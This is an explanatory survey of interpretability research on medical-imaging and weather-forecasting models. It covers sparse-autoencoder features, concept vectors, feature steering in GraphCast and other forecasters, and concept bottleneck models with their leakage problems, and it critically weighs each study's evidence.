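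Wesp and colleagues also used MedGemma to name features. It described the 100 features in each model that scored highest on an automatic measure of whether a feature has a single meaning. A separate run then tried to pick the correct description of each feature from five options, where random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. It picked correctly for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features.

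This test is easier than Renzulli and colleagues' because the wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen other features, and it's easy to reject "chest CT" when the images show a knee. The second run also used the same images that the first had used to write the description, so the test can't show whether the name fits other images that activate the feature. No clinician checked the names, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

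*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) tests, without labels, whether a model has a feature that tracks cell identity. Earlier work relied on human review or labelled cells to determine what a feature meant.

### Masking features that depend on the scanner

A feature can be useful even if nobody knows what it looks like. In *EXPOSE* (2026), Witte, Lennartz and colleagues used an SAE to reduce a pathology model's dependence on how a laboratory prepares and scans tissue. They predicted from small spots of prostate cancer tissue whether the cancer would return within five years.

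The SAE turned 768 activations into 3,840 features. The team had images of the same 8,141 spots from two set-ups, A and B, and trained a linear classifier on the features to tell the set-ups apart. They then set the features most predictive of set-up B to zero and trained a relapse classifier on the rest, using only images from set-up A. The table shows the average AUC, in percent.

| | Original activations | SAE, none masked | SAE, 256 masked | SAE, 3,500 masked |
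|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-ups A and B | 68.4 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Four unseen set-ups | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The gains are small. On set-ups A and B, most of the improvement comes from the SAE itself, and masking adds only about a quarter of a point. On the unseen set-ups, the AUC exceeds that of the original activations only after masking 3,500 of the 3,840 features. Even then, it is lower for unusually thin tissue sections (58.6 compared with 60.5).

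Masking 91% of the features also makes the relapse classifier much smaller, and small classifiers often transfer better to new data. Masking 3,500 random features would help show whether the choice of features matters. A hospital would also need data from its own set-up to know whether to mask 256 features or 3,500.

Witte and colleagues label each feature by what it predicts, so a "scanner-related" feature is one that helped to distinguish A from B. When they looked at the images, many of these features responded to similar tissue under both set-ups, and some responded to background. They leave a review by pathologists to future work.

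### Editing whole slides with features

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to generate counterfactual slides, which show how the tissue would have to change for a classifier to produce a different output. The SAE has 12,288 features and was trained on UNI2-h's activations for 141.1 million tiles from 8,641 cancer patients. The ten tiles that activate a feature most strongly serve as its visual definition.

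To turn "normal" into "tumour", the method picks the feature whose average activation differs most between the two classes, giving more weight to tiles that the classifier attends to. It then averages the *complete* feature lists of that feature's ten top tiles to get a prototype, p, and moves a tile's feature list towards it:

z′ = (1 − s)z + sp

With the usual s = 0.9, the new list is mostly the prototype. The method converts z′ back into an activation, mixes 10% of it with 90% of the original activation and gives the result to an image generator, which produces the new tile. The classifier then scores the slide with the new tile in place.

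Qin and colleagues tested nine class changes on 134 slides. For colon tissue, the tumour probability approached 1.0 after they edited about 6% of the tiles. Changing head and neck tumours from HPV-negative to HPV-positive (HPV is a virus that causes some of these cancers) was much harder. The HPV-positive probability passed 0.5 only after they edited half the tiles, and reached about 0.7 when they edited all of them.

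Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two pathologists per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than images from two simpler versions of the method. In 58 of 60, they found the edited image closer to the target class than the original was. This is the strongest expert check of any SAE study here, but the pathologists assessed the finished images, not the names of the features. They also judged plausibility against other generated images, not real tissue.

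One of the simpler versions changed only the chosen feature. This often produced artefacts or unintended changes in the tissue, which suggests that a single feature doesn't capture everything a pathologist means by "gland formation".

The prototype has the opposite problem, because it includes everything the ten tiles have in common, such as their stain, which Qin and colleagues did not normalise. A change in the prediction therefore shows that the classifier responds to tissue resembling those ten tiles, but not which of their properties matter. Repeating the edit with prototypes for unrelated features would show how much of the change depends on the chosen prototype.

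### Concept vectors from text

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) produces a concept's direction from its name. It uses a vision–language model, which learns from captioned pictures to give a picture and its description similar lists of numbers. For chest X-rays, the model was BiomedCLIP.

The model being explained has its own activations, so the team needs a way to translate. They run many X-rays through both models and fit a linear map, h, that turns BiomedCLIP's numbers for an image into the other model's activations. A second map goes in the opposite direction, and training also penalises text that comes back changed after a round trip through both. After that, a concept needs only a sentence:

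v = h(BiomedCLIP's numbers for the sentence)

The sensitivity calculation is the same as for any CAV. Nicolson and colleagues use raw scores and the last layer before the output, so sensitivities don't vary between images. Each sentence therefore has one sensitivity per class, and the calculation needs no images. A TCAV score could only be 0 or 1 here, so they rank sentences by the size of their sensitivity instead.

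They tested this on a network that detects four conditions, or none, in X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They used 5,000 random sentences from the radiologists' reports as concepts and counted how many of the top 50 sentences for each class were related to that class. They then trained a second network on data they had biased by removing every patient who had a partly collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

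| Class | Relevant sentences, standard network | Relevant sentences, biased network |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 74% | 76% |
| Partly collapsed lung | 56% | 4% |
| Enlarged heart | 94% | 90% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 90% | 80% |
| Fluid around the lung | 100% | 100% |

For partly collapsed lungs, 44 of the biased network's top 50 sentences mentioned support devices, including all of the top five, compared with 13 of 50 for the standard network. This is good evidence that the method can expose a strong bias. It also fits the biased network's AUC for the condition, which was 0.81 on test data with the same bias but 0.68 on the ordinary test data.

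An analyst would normally have only one network, though, and the standard network's 13 sentences are hard to interpret. They could mean that this network also relies on tubes to some extent, since many patients with collapsed lungs have them. Nicolson and colleagues list two other possible causes, errors in the translation between the models and noise in the gradient, but can't tell which applies. Another problem is that the sentences often describe several things at once. One of the top sentences for collapsed lungs mentions a catheter, fluid around the lung and the collapse.

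A TextCAV's direction may not match the words used to name it. The relevance score can't show whether it does, because an irrelevant sentence could rank at the top either because the concept was translated badly or because the network really uses something irrelevant. The researchers themselves judged how relevant the sentences were, and Nicolson and colleagues' slides list a session with a radiologist as future work. A direct check would be to train ordinary CAVs on labelled X-rays for a few of the concepts and see whether they point the same way as the TextCAVs.

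Text can also help name directions that another method has found. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) suggests descriptions and common words for CAVs whose meaning is unknown. The suggestions were meaningful for CAVs whose concepts the researchers already knew, but it is not yet known whether they help people understand unfamiliar CAVs.

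## Changing a concept inside a weather model

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models in its daily work since late June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts of track and strength that its specialists consult. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there in October 2026.

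The specialists still have to decide which model to believe. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. A forecaster who sees this would like to know what changed inside the model. Unlike the 2018 cyclone classifier, which only labeled pictures, a forecasting model predicts the future state of the atmosphere, so researchers can change a concept inside it and see whether the predicted storm grows or shrinks.

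### Finding a concept and showing that it matters

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as a cyclone, from a model's activations. As with nucleus size in the tumour detector, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. Measuring concept sensitivity tests whether it does, but only for a tiny change to the activations.

In steering, the researcher changes the activation by a noticeable amount, runs the rest of the model and compares the new forecast with the old one. Any difference between the forecasts must come from the change, but it can be hard to say what the change represents, as with the "eye" direction in the hurricane network.

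Finding a concept doesn't guarantee that steering will be useful. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes language models whose errors the researchers could not correct by changing the models' internal representations, even though those representations were near-perfect.

### Rainfall concepts in a Korean radar model

In *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicts rainfall over Korea one to six hours ahead. (They are not the team that introduced TCAV.) The network uses the past hour's radar images to assign each pixel of the map one of eight rainfall rates.

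The concepts were causes and types of rain, such as typhoons, sea-breeze convection and stationary fronts. About three quarters of the 7,343 labelled examples came from forecasters' reports and documents from a national weather institute. The rest came from studies that had sorted rainfall by clustering. The team kept the 63 concepts with at least 20 examples and trained a linear probe for each.

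The probes' average F1 score was 0.77. F1 combines precision P, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of real cases found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The accuracy was also 0.77, and the team sampled positives and negatives for each concept, so the two groups were probably about equal in size. Then a probe that always predicted "yes" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.77 is moderate. The team also split the examples at random, so the training and test data could contain different hours of the same rainfall.

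TCAV needs one score per class, but this network outputs a whole map of scores. The team therefore added up the scores for a rainfall class k over the pixels that the network assigns to that class:

Ψₖ = Σ fₖ(i, j), over pixels (i, j) where class k has the highest score

Suppose three pixels have scores of 5, 4 and −6 for the heaviest rain, and the network assigns only the first two to that class. Ψₖ is the sum of those two scores, 9. Including the third, dry pixel would reduce it to 3. The team then used the gradient of Ψₖ to compute TCAV scores as usual, over the maps where class k actually occurred.

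A drawback of this is that if heavy rain occurred but the network predicted it nowhere, Ψₖ and its gradient are both zero, so the map counts against every concept. The team found that the classes just below the heaviest one had low scores for all concepts, and concluded that the network neglects these classes. That may well be true, but such scores can't show which concepts the network would use if it did predict those classes.

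For rain above 30 millimetres an hour, the high-scoring concepts were those that forecasters associate with heavy rain, including typhoons and isolated thunderstorms. The team compared the concepts only with one another, not with random directions.

In a forecast from November 2020, moving the network's activation along the "easterlies rainfall" direction enlarged the area of heavier rain in the south of the rain system, and moving it the other way shrank the area. The "isolated" direction did the same for scattered light rain in a December forecast. The forecasts therefore respond to these directions, but a direction that simply meant "more rain" could have had the same effect. Two examples without random directions for comparison can't rule this out.

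Where falling snow melts, the wet flakes reflect radar strongly, so the radar overestimates the rain. This error is called the bright band. The probes classified bright-band examples as convection with a probability near 100%. The team had trained five versions of each probe to measure uncertainty, and the five hardly disagreed.

Kim, Choi and colleagues suggest that forecasters could treat a very confident "convection" result as a hint of this error, but a real thunderstorm should also produce one, so the hint is of little use without other data. There were too few bright-band examples to train a probe for them. The five versions shared the same activations and much of the same training data, so their agreement mostly shows that they make the same mistake.

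*Unsupervised Concept Discovery for Deep Weather Forecast Models with High-Resolution Radar Data* finds concepts by clustering a radar model's activations instead of using a fixed list of labels. Five forecasters judged whether rainfall patterns belonged together, and were 92% accurate on the model's groups and 80% accurate on groups based on human labels. The model's groups were at least about as coherent as the label-based ones, but five people are too few to show that they were better.

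### Features inside GraphCast

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) also started without labels. They studied GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model that forecasts global weather. GraphCast predicts six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as input for the next six. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 activations per point at each of 16 layers.

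They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 4,096 features on the eighth layer. This version keeps the 32 strongest features at each point and sets the others to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Some features followed the time of day or the season, and others marked rainforests, hot deserts or the tropical rain belt.

MacMillan and Ouellette looked for a cyclone feature using maps from 2019 to 2021 on which volunteers and other contributors had marked cyclones. They trained a separate probe on each feature. The best, feature 3243, had an F1 of 0.48 and followed Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis as they moved. The best single neuron had an F1 of 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette call essentially random.

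That comparison understates the neuron's performance, because points without a cyclone outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to 1. A probe that labeled every point a cyclone would have an F1 of only 0.0002. A neuron that detected every cyclone point, with false alarms at just 2% of the other points, would have 200 false alarms for each correct detection and an F1 of 2/(2 + 200), or about 0.01. With the same perfect recall, an F1 of 0.48 requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%. The SAE feature is therefore far more selective, but the neuron may still contain useful information. A CAV trained on all 512 neurons together would be a fairer comparison.

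The advantage over single neurons was also much smaller for atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), where the best neuron reached 0.30. No feature matched blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system obstructs other weather systems for days. The SAE processes one mesh point at a time, so it may be poorly suited to blocking, which forecasters recognise from a large, persistent pattern.

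Two features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast doesn't receive sea ice as an input, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables. They point out that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice, polar temperatures and sunlight all follow the seasons, so comparing the same month in years with much and little ice would be a better test.

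### Untrained networks and mesh-bound features

Some of this structure could exist without any learning, because days and seasons are already in the weather data. MacMillan and Ouellette checked by training another SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, but the 20 most active mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained model looked more like weather. The researchers made this comparison by eye, and running the cyclone probe on the random copy as well would be worthwhile.

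Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary of feature directions instead of the network. They used lists of numbers that other models had computed from satellite images of land. Of the features with learned directions, 88% matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, compared with 89% of those with random directions. Most of the learned features matched no group.

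Features can therefore look specific just because they are rarely active. Learning the directions did reduce the variation left unexplained by the reconstruction, from 22% to 2.7%. The cyclone feature matches cyclones in particular, which is better evidence than rarity alone, but testing a random dictionary would show how much of the 0.48 depends on training.

Other GraphCast features followed the structure of its mesh. GraphCast builds this mesh by repeatedly dividing the triangles of a 20-sided solid, and the points from the early divisions have extra long-range connections. MacMillan and Ouellette call the features that mark these points spurious, but leave open whether they harm the forecasts. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) later found that mesh-bound features can be important for GraphCast's accuracy despite having no ordinary physical meaning, so a list of only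 the features that meteorologists can name would omit them.

### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the strength of feature 3243 during a forecast. Let v be the activation at a mesh point, v̂ the SAE's reconstruction of it, α the feature's strength there and w the feature's direction. They multiplied α by 1 + γ, which adds γαw to the reconstruction, and then put back the part of v that the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

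new v = (v̂ + γαw) + (v − v̂) = v + γαw

The reconstruction cancels out, so the SAE's errors don't affect the forecast. If α = 4, w = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 0.1, the edit adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32). For a very small γ, the effect on any output is γα times the concept sensitivity along w.

The forecast began on 28 August 2021, as Ida started to intensify rapidly into a Category 4 hurricane, and ran for ten days. The researchers applied the edit at every six-hour step, with seven values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values consistently gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and negative values gave a weaker storm. At every setting except 0.5, Ida kept roughly the same path and dissipated over land. The researchers report that the other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

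At 0.5 the storm intensified without limit and became physically impossible. The repeated edits may have contributed, because a stronger storm probably activates the feature more, so the next edit adds more. If each edited step raised the feature's strength by 20%, five steps would multiply it by about 2.5. Editing only the first step would show the effect of one edit without this feedback.

The researchers also tested whether the edited forecasts obeyed the laws of physics. They checked hydrostatic balance, in which the change of pressure with height supports the weight of the air, and conservation of mass, which requires air that flows together horizontally to leave vertically. Both largely held outside the extreme settings.

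The third test is specific to rotating storms. At a distance r from the eye, the inward force from the pressure difference should roughly balance the effects of the wind u circling the storm:

pressure force = u²/r + fu

Here f depends on latitude and is about 0.00007 per second where Ida was. At 50 kilometres from the eye, a wind of 50 metres per second needs a pressure force of 0.0535 metres per second squared, and a wind of 55 metres per second needs about 0.0644. A 10% stronger wind therefore needs a pressure force about 20% stronger. An edit that raised only the wind would fail the test. At the intermediate settings, wind and pressure changed together as they should.

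### The model's own concept or a repaired disturbance

These tests show that the edited forecasts contain plausible storms. They provide less evidence about feature 3243, because eight more layers process the activation after the edit. Training has adjusted those layers to produce realistic weather, so they might turn many kinds of disturbance into a balanced storm. In language models, researchers have seen later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones, which they call self-repair. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility and leave it to future research.

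Ida's strength rose steadily with γ, which is good evidence that the forecast depends on this direction. If the later layers had simply removed the disturbance, the storm's strength would not have changed. It is less clear that the direction represents cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette mention that such a feature might only detect strong rotation. Adding rotation would also strengthen a storm, and the later layers could then supply the matching pressure.

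An obvious control is to add a random direction of the same length at the same mesh points. If the forecast stayed balanced, the balance would come from the later layers. Setting γ to −1 would remove the feature completely and show whether the storm persists without it, but the published experiment stops at −0.5.

Another interesting test would be to add the feature over a calm tropical sea and see whether a storm forms. The published edit can't do this because γαw is zero wherever α is zero. The experiment therefore shows only that the feature can change an existing storm.

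*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, a follow-up, suggests that no single feature controls a storm's strength. Across seven cyclones, amplifying a GraphCast feature associated with convection reduced the error in sea-level pressure by a median of 51%, and amplifying another associated with rotation near the surface reduced it by a median of 42%.

Those medians use the best amplification for each storm, which the researchers could identify only by comparing the forecasts with what had happened. If the options include leaving the feature unchanged, the best one can never increase the error. A forecaster would have to choose an effective amplification without knowing the outcome.

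Steering can also have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that in language models, the same edit can push outputs in different directions depending on context and disturb unrelated features. For a weather model, one would want to know whether a given γ strengthens every storm by a similar amount and how it changes the forecast elsewhere.

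### A heatwave feature

In an ordinary SAE, every feature's strength is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Cheon (2026) argues in *Beyond Linear Superposition* that this suits weather badly because many weather patterns set in abruptly or level off. Cheon's alternative, KAN-SAE, learns a separate curve for each feature. On a small weather model called SONNY, KAN-SAE used 975 of its 1,024 features, while an ordinary SAE used 566.

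The two counts use different criteria. An ordinary feature counts if it is ever active, while a KAN-SAE feature counts if its curve exceeds a cut-off that Cheon set after looking at the data. The ordinary SAE also lacked the training term that MacMillan and Ouellette added to revive unused features, and it reconstructed the activations slightly better (86.6% of the variation versus 84.2%). It's too early to conclude, as Cheon does, that learned curves are essential.

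The examples are more persuasive. One KAN-SAE feature was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. The ordinary SAE's closest match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut, both kinds of SAE had a feature within 3 degrees of the storm's centre.

Cheon then added the heatwave feature's direction to the activations during the heatwave. The largest edit made the 24-hour forecast 1.42 °C warmer on average over Europe and more than 3 °C warmer in parts of France and Spain. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the size of the edit, which Cheon takes to mean that the feature represents a continuous scale of heatwave intensity. Cheon writes in the abstract that steering also confirmed the typhoon feature, but the paper's steering experiments cover only the heatwave.

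The straight line is less informative than it seems, because Cheon edited the last main block of the network. If little more than a fixed weighted sum follows, adding *any* direction will change the output roughly in proportion to the amount added, and will change temperature, pressure and the other variables together in a fixed pattern. In GraphCast, eight layers followed the edit, so its result is a stronger test of how the model uses a feature. The lack of warming outside Europe is also hard to interpret, because Cheon doesn't make clear whether the edit applied to the whole globe or only part of it.

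### Choosing what to retrain for typhoons

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, used features to improve a model. Typhoons are so rare that extra training on them can make forecasts of ordinary weather worse. Their method, TaCT, limits the extra training to situations in which certain features are active. They applied it to Baguan, a global weather model from Alibaba:

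1. Train an SAE on one layer.
2. For each of a few hundred extreme-weather cases, search for a small change to the active features that would bring the forecast closer to what happened.
3. Select the features that needed the largest changes on average.
4. Add a small trainable correction to the layer, and switch it on only where at least one selected feature exceeds a threshold.

The search in the second step minimises

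(forecast error)² + λ × (total change to the features)

where the second term discourages changes that don't help much. This makes the selection depend on the forecast, whereas a probe would select features that merely accompany typhoons.

TaCT reduced the error in three-day forecasts of typhoons' central pressure by 9.3% and of their wind speed by 4.8%, and it hardly changed forecasts of other variables. The table compares ways of choosing the features by the average error in central pressure, in pascals, over three ocean regions.

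| Where the correction applies | Error |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 91.4 |
| Where randomly chosen features are active | 93.9 |
| Where features chosen by a simpler statistical method are active | 88.1 |
| Where features chosen by TaCT are active | 86.5 |

TaCT clearly beats the random choice, which is the kind of control that the Hurricane Ida experiment lacked. TaCT's lead over the simpler statistical method is doubtful, because the gap between them is only 1.6. When the team repeated TaCT with other random seeds, its average error varied by more than that, from 84.8 to 87.8.

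A lower error also doesn't prove that the selected features caused the original mistakes. The features determine where the correction applies, but the correction can learn any adjustment that reduces the error there. A feature could be useful simply because it is active near typhoons.

The feature names should also be treated with caution, because a language model that accepts images wrote them. One selected feature, "Polar Vortex Edge Filamentation", was active in 62% of typhoon cases. Errors fell by 6.5% when it was active, but they also fell by 7.0% when "Solar Radiation", which TaCT had not selected, was active, perhaps because the two are often active together. Ren and colleagues give a plausible explanation of how another selected feature, "Transient Waves", could affect typhoons, but they don't report steering that feature to test it.

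### Fluid flow without ready-made concepts

Cyclones are compact and people have mapped them for decades, so a cyclone feature is easy to recognise. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) tried a harder case in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*. They trained an SAE with 22,528 features on Walrus, a foundation model for fluids and similar systems, and examined simulations of layers of fluid sliding past each other.

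To decide which of the many features to examine, the researchers looked for ones whose activity rose and fell with enstrophy, which measures the total amount of swirling in the fluid. The best had a correlation of 0.85. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the time order of the enstrophy values 100 times and set a threshold of 0.30, which only 1% of the shuffled correlations exceeded. With the original values, about 10% of the features, or more than 2,000, passed this threshold.

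Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy doesn't identify the important features. The shuffling probably also made the threshold too low. Enstrophy changes smoothly during a simulation, and two smooth curves often correlate even if they are unrelated, but shuffling removes this smoothness. Comparing features with the enstrophy of a different simulation would preserve the smoothness and give a stricter threshold.

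Some features looked meaningful at first, because the same ten were active in similar parts of the flow early in two of the simulations. The resemblance disappeared later. Accumulated forecast errors can't be the reason, because Walrus received the true simulation as input at every step. The features might represent something that physicists have no name for, or the SAE might describe complicated flow badly. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell which, and they advise caution about claims that such models have "learned" physics.

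Another way to choose features for steering is to start with those that contribute most to the activations. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) did this for an air-pollution model, with a separate SAE for each of 48 blocks. The researchers ranked all the features, removed each of the top ten in turn and chose two of them for steering. This method doesn't require a list of physical concepts in advance, but someone still has to work out what the chosen features represent.

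## Models that predict through concepts by design

Most of the methods so far look for concepts in a model trained without them. A concept bottleneck model is designed to predict concept values first, then compute its answer from those values alone. The idea is older than deep learning's success with images, but ordinary networks became more accurate than the early versions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived it with a simple way to convert almost any neural network into a concept bottleneck model. They expect the design to work directly on the tasks in the early studies of breast cancer slides, cardiac MRI and storms.

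### How a concept bottleneck works

The recipe is to resize one layer so that it has exactly one neuron per concept, and to penalise wrong concept values during training. If h is the network up to that layer and g is the part after it, then

ĉ = h(x)

answer = g(ĉ)

where ĉ is the list of predicted concept values. For a knee X-ray, h might output "bone spurs 2, narrowing of the joint space 1", and g would turn those two numbers into a grade of arthritis.

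Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** h learns to predict the concepts from images, and g separately learns to predict the answer from the *true* concept values.
- **Sequential:** h learns first, and g then learns from h's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn together, with the loss (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

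Joint training does little to keep the concept values accurate when λ is small. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer.

A doctor can correct a concept value while using the model. Suppose g is the formula

grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × spurs + 0.6 × narrowing

With 2 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, the grade is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the "spurs" are an artefact and changes the 2 to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.8. The calculation also explains the first prediction by showing that the supposed spurs added a full point to the grade.

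### The knee X-ray experiment

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Their models predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which they reduced to a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts described bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and hardened bone in different parts of the joint.

| Model | Error in grade | Error in concepts |
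|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.53 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.53 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.68 |

The errors are root mean squares, in grade points for the grade and in standard deviations for the concepts. The ordinary network doesn't output concepts, so its concept error of 0.68 comes from the best linear probe on its activations. The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy here.

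Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck improved the most when all ten were replaced, which makes sense because its g was trained on true concept values.

This is close to the ideal case for a bottleneck, because radiologists assign the grade by looking at these same features. The labels may also have helped, because radiologists assessed most of the features only in people with a grade of at least 2 in either knee at any visit, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. The "true" values therefore depended partly on the grade, which a doctor correcting the feature values for a new X-ray would not have.

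Bird photographs were harder to classify, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and 200 possible species. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two bottlenecks about 24%.

### What the labels cost and what they save

These models need training data labeled with every concept they use. A CAV may need only a few dozen examples, but the knee model used ten concept values for each of more than 20,000 training images.

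The labels can partly pay for themselves. On the knees, the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the training set is very large. The bottleneck's excess error, meaning the error that more data could remove, is then at most this fraction of the ordinary model's:

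((k/d) × σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ²_Y and σ²_C are the noise in the answer and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, an answer noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the fraction is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 0.5. So concept labels save the most data when experts can judge the concepts more reliably than the answer.

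### What the design guarantees

Two knees with the same ten concept values must get the same grade, because g takes only those values as input. Changing a concept value also shows exactly how the grade depends on it. A TCAV score guarantees neither, since an ordinary network may use the concept, something correlated with it, or many other things at once.

The design doesn't guarantee that a concept value means what its name suggests. The heart ultrasound model that estimated every patient's full ventricle at about 2 millilitres was also a bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their knee model. When they set λ to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

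### Leakage

Suppose a jointly trained network outputs 1.1 for spurs in mild cases and 1.4 in severe ones. Both values round to 1, so the concept predictions look accurate, but g can use the decimals to tell mild cases from severe ones. This is leakage, in which the concept values carry information about the answer that the true concepts don't contain.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

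- leakage about the answer: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, Cⱼ is another concept and Y is the answer.

The first evidence came soon after Koh and colleagues' paper, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same knee X-rays and bird images. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, its saliency maps showed that a network could predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the image outside the concept's location. The same year, another group found that continuous concept values, such as probabilities, let the second half of the model pick up information about other concepts or the answer.

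A more direct test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain. The labels then contain no information about the images, so a model that predicts only through its concepts should do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its design passed this test on everyday photographs, while a "label-free" bottleneck, which doesn't need human concept labels, leaked strongly.

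*Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates both forms of leakage for four designs. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a design that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the score doesn't show that the design prevents leakage through a bottleneck. Each figure comes from a single training run.

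One remedy is to round each concept's score to "present" or "absent" before passing it to g. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this design, called a hard bottleneck. Rounding would remove the extra information encoded in the decimals, but it would also discard real uncertainty, such as a 55% chance of a spur.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. If the list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles. The model needs extra information to reach its answer, and the aim should be to keep that information from interfering with the named concepts.

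He tested this on birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid with the 22 concepts and 500 unnamed activations identified 73.3%, and predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did. In hybrids like this, correcting the concepts often has little or no effect on the answer. To fix this, he added a training term that measures the error in the answer after all the concepts are replaced with their true values. With this term, corrections improved the hybrid's answers.

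For each species, he also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the hybrid and the strict bottleneck had 4.3 of the five in common, about as many as two strict bottlenecks did (4.5). He concludes that the hybrid and the strict bottleneck use the concepts similarly, and asks why only one should count as interpretable.

The comparison leaves out the other activations. Five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the gain of 26 percentage points suggests that here they often did. For at least a quarter of the birds, the hybrid was right where the strict bottleneck was wrong, and the 22 named concepts probably don't explain why. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts is far less accurate and explains no more. This is a good argument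 for using the hybrid, but a weaker one for trusting its explanation of a particular case.

### When a correction makes things worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that nobody will check hundreds of concepts for every patient, so doctors will correct a few and leave the rest unchanged.

Even without leakage, correcting a concept can make the prediction less accurate. In the knee formula above, suppose the true values are 1 for spurs and 2 for narrowing, which gives a grade of 1.9. The model predicts 2 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, which gives 1.8 because the two errors nearly cancel out. If the doctor corrects only the spurs, the grade falls to 1.3.

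A side channel adds another way for the model to fail. Suppose the model overcounts spurs by 1 on images from a certain scanner, and has learned to subtract 0.5 from the grade on those images through its unnamed activations. The errors cancel, so the original grade is right. If a doctor then corrects the spur count, the model still subtracts 0.5, and the grade is too low.

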